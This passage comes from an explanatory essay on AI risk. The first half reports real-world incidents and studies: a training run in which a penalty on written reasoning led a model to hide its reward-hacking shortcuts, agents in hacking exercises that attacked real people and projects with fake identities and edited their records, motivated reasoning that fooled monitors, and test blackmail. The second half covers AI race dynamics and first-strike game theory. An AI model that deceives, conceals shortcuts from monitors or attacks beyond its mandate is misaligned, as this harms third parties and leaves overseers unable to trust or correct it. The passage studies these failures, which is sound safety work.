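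The researchers planted the knowledge of how to cheat, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not discovered these particular tricks during its own training. The experiment therefore shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but provides little evidence of how often models learn to do so unaided. However, the weaknesses in the coding tasks were real. The researchers removed some protections but added no new loopholes.

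### The penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers who can read a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise the model for any mention of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning as well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives detailed figures. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

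Anyone who had counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

This is a specification failure because the developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty applied only to shortcuts that appeared in the model's reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of the text, and leaving it out scored better because the shortcut still earned a reward. The penalty did not measure how open the reasoning was, and that openness then declined, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict. The AI did not need to intend to conceal anything, because training favours whichever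 outputs score best.

The loss was also unusually awkward. Developers can revise a bad proxy if they notice what is going wrong, but in this run the proxy damaged one of their ways of noticing.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Still, the decline occurred in a small run that was not part of a production model, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its shortcuts.

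Penalising only a model's final answers may still make its written reasoning less revealing. In the toy experiments reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated in a certain way. The models stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning too, even where it was relevant to completing the task. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks such policies have so far kept training from doing much damage to monitoring, but that monitoring is getting harder anyway, partly because models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

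### An attack on a real software project

AISI's best-known incident happened in July 2026, while it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

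In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

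Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that it used deception to complete its task, because the intended routes were difficult and it kept looking for others. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

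The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had disabled the filters and left the agents with open internet access. He is right that these decisions made the attack possible, and AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered them as models improved. But those decisions don't explain why a model with other options would choose to defraud a stranger.

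AISI (2026) took up that question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The edits did not lower the rate of attacks (The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people.

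Mythos 5's reasoning often contained bad arguments that the target was simulated. It never argued wrongly that a target was real, though a model that was merely confused should sometimes have done so. AISI calls this motivated reasoning because the errors consistently favoured continuing the task.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers.

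### Four more incidents at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own analysis of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

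The worst case again involved Mythos 5. It published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but that may have been luck, since the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

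In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view, concluding that it had put too much trust in what they wrote. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Strengthening such signs in the record made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. Anthropic identified two faults, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

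Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that the situation was real, but AISI found that explicit statements about a real person did not reduce the model's attacks. The scenarios were different, and a sentence in a summary may be less persuasive than other evidence. Either way, the model needed far too much evidence before it would stop.

Biased reasoning also undermines monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that read models' reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's text led them to treat the environment as simulated. This differs from Google's run, where the shortcut was missing from the reasoning altogether, because here the reasoning contained an excuse. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen did better.

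The evidence from these incidents fits an agent that pursues a narrow objective at other people's expense much better than it fits one with a hidden goal of its own. While trying to register an account, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number and tried to use other people's payment credentials. It sought these only as a means to the flag, which makes this a small, real example of a convergent instrumental goal. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of aims beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight or work with other agents. In the AISI test, one agent did publicly offer to collaborate with others and left accounts that later agents found and used, but this too served the exercise.

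### How far developers have reduced the failures

Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the difference, and it found in a separate test that extra training on good behavior reduced biased reasoning.

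A less encouraging explanation is that newer models are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from this awareness. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its own results. Whenever the newer models took harmful actions in the simulation, they had first written, correctly, that it was a simulation.

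The trend is also not the same everywhere. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Progress looks clearer on some older tests. Anthropic had put models from several developers in fictional situations where some of them resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced its own model's blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that it considers the behaviour gone from newer models. However, Anthropic found related behaviour in more recent case studies, in which agents altered records, hid a code change and coached a person standing in for a user.

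Tests for deliberate sabotage have produced some reassuring results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed cases.

AI may also help fix its own faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to improve several safety scores at once without losing much general ability.

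The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. The researchers were somewhat disadvantaged because they had to propose their methods in a single attempt. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the agents' results.

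Good public tests already existed for all ten failures, which helped. A safety score is a proxy, and the extra checks are reassuring mainly because they make it less likely that the agents had simply learned to satisfy the score. Many alignment problems have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on these problems could produce a convincing case that a system is safe, but with a serious error that neither people nor AI had noticed. This could happen even if every AI involved was trying to help.

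### From present systems to far more capable ones

The incidents of 2026 weaken Thorstad's objection that many known examples of misgeneralised goals came from very simple systems. Mythos 5 was among the most capable models, and it could describe the harm it was about to do. But nothing it did came close to threatening humanity. The damage was small, and ordinary precautions stopped the worst attempts.

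We also can't infer from these incidents how often such behaviour would occur in normal use. AISI and Anthropic were running hacking exercises with the usual filters switched off, and the figure of 10 runs out of 122 applies only to those conditions. Anthropic thinks the same conduct is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, so its judgment about untested situations deserves some caution.

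Risk can rise even as AI systems misbehave less often. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* notes that Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned yet and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, who makes fewer mistakes than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. If a new model goes wrong a tenth as often as the old one, but people trust it with work where a mistake does a hundred times the damage, the expected harm is ten times greater.

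Models' awareness of being tested makes it even harder to draw conclusions about more powerful systems. thezvi quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon considered sabotage and decided against it, reasoning that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." The decision was right, but a system that expected to get away with sabotage would not have this reason to refrain. Conversely, a model may misbehave because it believes the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting such cases as important evidence of misalignment, which seems sensible given how readily Mythos 5 reached that belief when it was false.

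No experiment has yet shown what an AI would do with a real opportunity to take control, and the incidents are poor evidence of what one would do. An agent that cheats in a capture-the-flag exercise may have no goal that lasts beyond the exercise, and so no reason to plan a treacherous turn.

The incidents are mixed evidence for the hope that gradual progress will give people warning. Mythos 5's deception was clumsy enough for the maintainer to see through it, and AISI responded by restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, much as Garfinkel's comparison with children would suggest. But AISI also judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because a person happened to be careful. Google's training run also shows that developers can remove the warning sign while the behaviour behind it becomes more common.

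## Why do competing developers take risks that none of them wants?

A developer that knows how to make its AI safer may still decide not to, because precautions take time and a rival might finish first. The winner of the race gets the profit or the military advantage, but if its AI causes a catastrophe, almost everyone is harmed, including people who had no part in the decision. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

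Suppose a shortcut in testing raises a company's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by 10 percentage points. It also adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $100 billion and the world $10 trillion. On average, the shortcut earns the company $10 billion and costs it $1 billion, so it looks like a good bet for the company, even though it costs the world an average of $100 billion.

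This can't be the whole explanation, since an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. Whatever one developer does to improve its chance of winning the race also lowers the others' chances, and that alone can lead them to take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

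A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are only two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. The follower compares two options:

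- Undercutting the leader is worth almost s − d, the chance that its own, less safe AI succeeds.
- Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).

The trailing developer will undercut the leader if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore d/e, or 1 if its lead d is at least as large as the enmity e.

If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the follower could beat a completely safe leader with a safety level just under 0.8, which is better for it than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. The leader would then cut its precautions to get back in front, and the follower would cut its own again. This stops when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because the follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, and losing is already worth 0.2 to it. At that point the chance of disaster is 60%. With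 an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

If the leader had won with complete safety, the result would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. Instead it is worth 0.4 and 0.2. Both teams would gladly agree to return to complete safety, but without some way to enforce the agreement, the follower could again win by cutting its safety to just below 0.8. The worse outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

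The model leaves out everyone who isn't racing, so the first externality doesn't contribute to this result. If the teams bore only a fraction of the harm, they would take even greater risks.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider larger fields and teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random from the range between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and that shortcuts gain little. For a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

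| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, it is always safest if nobody knows anything about capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains only a little, on average, from a shortcut, so it has much less reason to take one than a team that knows a rival is just behind it.

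The other patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The result about information depends heavily on how the race works. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that public information is usually safer than private information. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Recommending secrecy based on the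 earlier model would therefore be rash, especially since secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to build trust or verify that an agreement is being kept.

Reducing enmity between developers is a more dependable remedy, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model it never increases the danger. They suggest doing this by sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

### When safer technology raises the risk

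Unlike that model, the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets developers wait until they understand their technology better. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without danger, but its rival may have won by then.

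Safety research can make such a race more dangerous through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because each risky act has become safer. In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold off on deploying while one is ahead, and deploy only the weaker version if the other catches up. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage.

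If the other settings in that example stay the same, reducing the danger of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Further reductions lower the overall chance, because the states are already taking as much risk as they can. But even cutting the danger to 6% would leave the overall chance at about 6%, still higher than the original 4% or so.

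Safety research is more likely to backfire between mild rivals than between bitter ones, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research is harmful. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small advance until they can offer a large one, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. The model assumes that states know how dangerous each version is. If they underestimate the danger, they may already be deploying the most dangerous version, in which case safety research helps.

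Their second finding complicates the idea that a large lead makes a race safer. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful. The dangerous rival is in between, close enough to win, but only by cutting corners on safety. When enmity is high and the weaker technology works reasonably well, the overall risk falls if this rival catches up. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

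### Don't customers pay for safety?

Competition often makes products safer. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, and carmakers advertise their safety records. A critic of Allan Dafoe's 2020 essay on AI governance made this point and argued that competition reduces safety mainly when buyers think the improvement isn't worth the price. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2% of buyers took them. On this view, the problem with AI is the harm to outsiders, and a dangerous system that threatened only its developer and customers would be much less worrying.

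Dafoe replied that he meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than the customer. Competition rewards precautions that help a developer win, but not the others. He also said that a race can go wrong even if it harms no outsiders, and compared it to an auction in which every bidder pays, win or lose. Each bidder risks only their own money, but together they waste a great deal of it. The pressure is strongest when the competitors are closely matched, because a little extra effort then makes the most difference.

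Stafford and colleagues' work supports him on this. Both of their main results still held in a version of their model where a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

Customers will pay for a lot of ordinary safety, such as a coding assistant that doesn't cheat on its tests or delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether the next model could help someone attack a power grid, because one customer's choice barely affects that danger.

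### The case against racing

None of this shows that a state would be wise to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start from their opponents' view, which has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, and revise two of the numbers assigned to its outcomes. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a state, depending on what its rival does.

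| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revisions | 3 | 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both states would prefer that neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because they think its supporters underestimate the dangers. Supporters often hope that technical research will make AI do what its developers intend, but that would leave other dangers, such as deliberate misuse or a war to stop a rival from winning. A race also leaves less time for the research. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use if competition keeps its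 developer from stopping. Legislation and treaties also take time, however fast the technology moves.

The value of racing alone is lowered from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind might still defend itself, catch up by stealing the leading model, or slow the leader through sabotage.

Under the revised numbers, racing is no longer always better than restraint, but it is never worse. The two do equally well if the rival holds back, and racing does better if the rival races. Restraint therefore needs some further advantage to be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring benefits of its own and that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

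They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much the second point matters. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state races, and will hold back with probability p if the state holds back. Restraint is then worth 3p and racing is worth 1, so restraint is better if p is more than a third. With the supporters' original numbers, p would have to be more than two-thirds. Inspections and penalties for cheating could raise p, so much of the argument depends on whether states can verify an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

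### The Uber crash

Real decisions are much harder to interpret than these models. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

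Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Matousek and Bort, citing employees and internal documents, report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the engineers also wanted to impress the new chief executive, who planned to ride in one of the cars around April.

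Uber was also far behind Waymo. Business Insider reported that Uber's cars had trouble averaging 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles in California in 2017. Uber looks rather like the desperate laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe.

The official investigation gives technical reasons for Uber's braking decisions. Uber told the NTSB that it delayed braking because false alarms could have caused extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. It switched off the Volvo's own automatic brakes because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and attributes several contributing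 failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

Both accounts could be true. False alarms are a technical problem, but a company in a hurry has less time to solve it. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo's brakes could stay on, and it put a second operator back in each car. These precautions were evidently feasible, but a badly run company might have neglected them even without rivals, so the crash is only weak evidence that races cause accidents. It is a clearer example of an externality, because the woman who died had no stake in Uber's success.

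### What AI companies say about their rivals

AI companies have said openly that some of their precautions depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for its most capable models. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

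Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which resembles a step in Armstrong and colleagues' downward spiral. The conditions should slow the spiral, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second may seem to add little risk. Every company could reason this way. OpenAI's leaders also make the decision themselves, although its *Preparedness Framework* provides for expert advice and oversight by a board committee.

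Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. It announced the change in February, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

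This argument assumes that the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that carry on. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in skill but all mind a disaster equally. If either of two teams withdrew, the other could build its AI in complete safety. Anthropic may well be right that real developers differ in how much they mind a disaster, but each has an interest in believing that it is the careful one. A company that only wanted the revenue could give the same explanation.

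GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that under the new policy Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's if they were more effective and cost about the same. That would let competition improve safety rather than weaken it, but only where the improvement adds little cost. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but gives it credit for admitting this openly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

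### Chip controls

States can also try to win by slowing a rival down. In 2022 the United States subsidised chip factories at home and tightened limits on semiconductor exports to China, partly to keep the Chinese military from using them in new weapons. China was investing heavily in its own chip industry.

Whether such controls make the race safer depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team case, with an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the controls also anger the rival enough to raise enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.4. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls could also turn a rival that had nearly caught up into a desperate laggard. Controls strict enough to make the rival give up could reduce the danger, while milder ones might increase it.

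The controls do not prove that the United States is racing either, because a government that only wanted to deny advanced weapons to a rival's army might adopt the same controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a state is racing only if its actions on advanced AI are driven mainly by the aim of developing it first.

### What would count as evidence against a race?

By that standard, they thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's research, which found no support for the view that China was pursuing such a race. This is reasonable evidence against an all-out contest between states at that time, but much weaker evidence about companies,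 which can compete fiercely for customers while hiring each other's staff.

Talk of an AI race is poor evidence of whether one exists. The US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and companies have cited competition with China when arguing against regulation, but they might do so even if they felt no pressure to cut corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn, however, that such talk could start a race by convincing the other side that one has begun.

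The best test of this theory is how developers act when safety measures would put them at a disadvantage. If the theory is right, their safeguards should weaken as rivals get closer and recover when one developer pulls ahead. It would count against the theory if a company with a close competitor repeatedly delayed profitable models because of its own test results, or if several companies kept expensive safeguards that no law required and no customer noticed. Caution from a company with a long lead would be little evidence against it, because Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that too.

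## How can capable AI tools create pressure to strike first?

A state that builds its AI carefully, keeps it under control and has no wish to attack anyone could still make war more likely. If AI makes surprise attacks more effective, the state and its rivals have more to fear from each other. A government that expects an attack may then strike first, even though it would much prefer peace.

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive from preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks first because it believes an attack on it is coming very soon. In a preventive war, no attack is close, but the state expects its rival to grow much stronger and prefers to fight while it can still win. AI could contribute to either by making surprise attacks more destructive or by shifting the balance of power very quickly.

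### Mutual fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem of pre-emption with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he guesses what the burglar is thinking. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether such fears can multiply a small initial chance of attack even when both sides calculate rationally and understand their predicament.

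A simple game shows what drives the decision to strike first. Two states in a crisis must each choose to wait or attack without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state's values mirror them.

| The state's choice | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Attack | −2 | −6 |

Peace is the best outcome for both, so a state that is sure its rival will wait should wait too. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability p, waiting is worth −10p on average, and attacking is worth −2(1 − p) − 6p, or −2 − 4p. Attacking is therefore better when p is above 1/3.

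Now suppose AI helps whichever side moves first to find and disable the other's forces. The payoff is −1 for striking a rival that waits, −20 for suffering a first strike, and −10 for a mutual attack. The expected payoff is then −1 − 9p for attacking and −20p for waiting, so the threshold falls to 1/11. Neither state has become more aggressive, and both still prefer peace to every other outcome, but each now does better to attack if it sees more than about a 9% chance that the other will.

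In general, the threshold is c/(c + s), where c is what a side loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, and s is the loss it avoids by attacking a rival that was going to attack. AI lowered c from 2 to 1 by making attacks less damaging to the attacker, and raised s from 4 to 10 by making each side more vulnerable. The drop in c alone would have lowered the threshold to 1/5, and the rise in s alone would have lowered it to 1/6.

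Fear can also spread from nervous governments to calm ones. Suppose that, in the original game, neither state knows what sort of government it faces. There is a 10% chance that the rival is determined to attack, a 15% chance that it is very nervous and will attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5%, and a 15% chance that it is fairly nervous and will attack above 20%. Otherwise it is calm and follows the 1/3 rule. The 10% chance of facing a determined attacker is enough to make very nervous governments attack, which raises the chance of being attacked to 25%. Fairly nervous governments then attack too, which raises it to 40%, and at that level calm governments also attack. If the chance of facing a determined attacker had been 4%, no other kind of government would have attacked.

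Warning systems can trigger the same reasoning. Suppose a state thinks there is a 1% chance of attack on a given night of a crisis. Its sensors detect 95% of real attacks but also raise the alarm on 5% of quiet nights. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is coming is about 16%. At that probability, a government should wait in the original game but strike in the AI version.

Pre-emptive wars have been rare. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter, found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the losses from the war itself, although even a smaller advantage narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The historical record is reassuring about ordinary crises,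 but it comes from a period when few states could hope to disarm an opponent with a single strike.

### When attacking is easier than defending

Some weapons cause more of this fear than others. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make its rivals less safe. He argued that the danger depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. States can feel safe without threatening anyone if defence is easier. But when attack is easier and the preparations look the same, even peaceful states have reason to arm, suspect each other and perhaps strike early.

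Hacking comes close to that worst case. A state that wants to know a rival's plans has to break into the rival's networks, and it could later use the same access to do damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that many analysts expect AI to help cyber attackers more than defenders, which would add to the pressure to break in first.

Military AI is also hard to distinguish from civilian AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two are often functionally identical, so inspectors could check an arms control agreement only by examining each state's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware.

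AI is far from certain to favour attackers overall. In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that it will help defenders on land, because an army trying to take territory has to cross open ground, where better sensors and aim make it an easier target. Drones have already had something like this effect. But he thinks a state that could both clear intruders from its own networks and disable its enemy's networks might have a large advantage until the enemy adapted.

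### A rising rival whose promises cannot bind it

Preventive war is more puzzling, since two sides that can see power shifting should be able to negotiate. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) reasons that because war harms both sides, there should be some peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that the obstacle to such a settlement is a growing rival's inability to commit to honouring the terms once it is strong, rather than the growth itself.

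Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and another 100 next year. If they went to war now, the winner would take everything in both years, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 150 to it and 30 to its rival. Both would do better if the stronger state took 155 over the two years and its rival took 45.

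By next year, though, AI will have reversed the odds. The rival could then get 70 of that year's 100 by fighting, after costs, so it would refuse any smaller share. That would leave the declining state with 30 at most. Even if the rival gave up all 100 this year, the declining state would get no more than 130 from peace over the two years, so it attacks now. If AI reduced the declining state's chance of winning only from 80% to 60%, that state could get up to 170 from peace, and the two could make a deal.

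Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. A dispute over advanced chips could belong to the last group, because conceding on chips today might weaken a state in every later negotiation.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war before any state builds it is significant. A state close to building it could promise never to dominate the others, but they could not hold it to that promise. As in the example, the size and speed of the shift matter most. If AI strengthens a state gradually, its rivals can catch up or renegotiate.

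Leaders act on the shift in power they expect, which may not be the one that would occur. RAND, an American research organisation, ran exercises in which people played US officials responding to an AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Role-play is limited evidence of what officials would do with real lives at stake, but the result fits the theory's prediction that leaders who believe in such an advantage will act hastily.

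### The railway timetables of 1914

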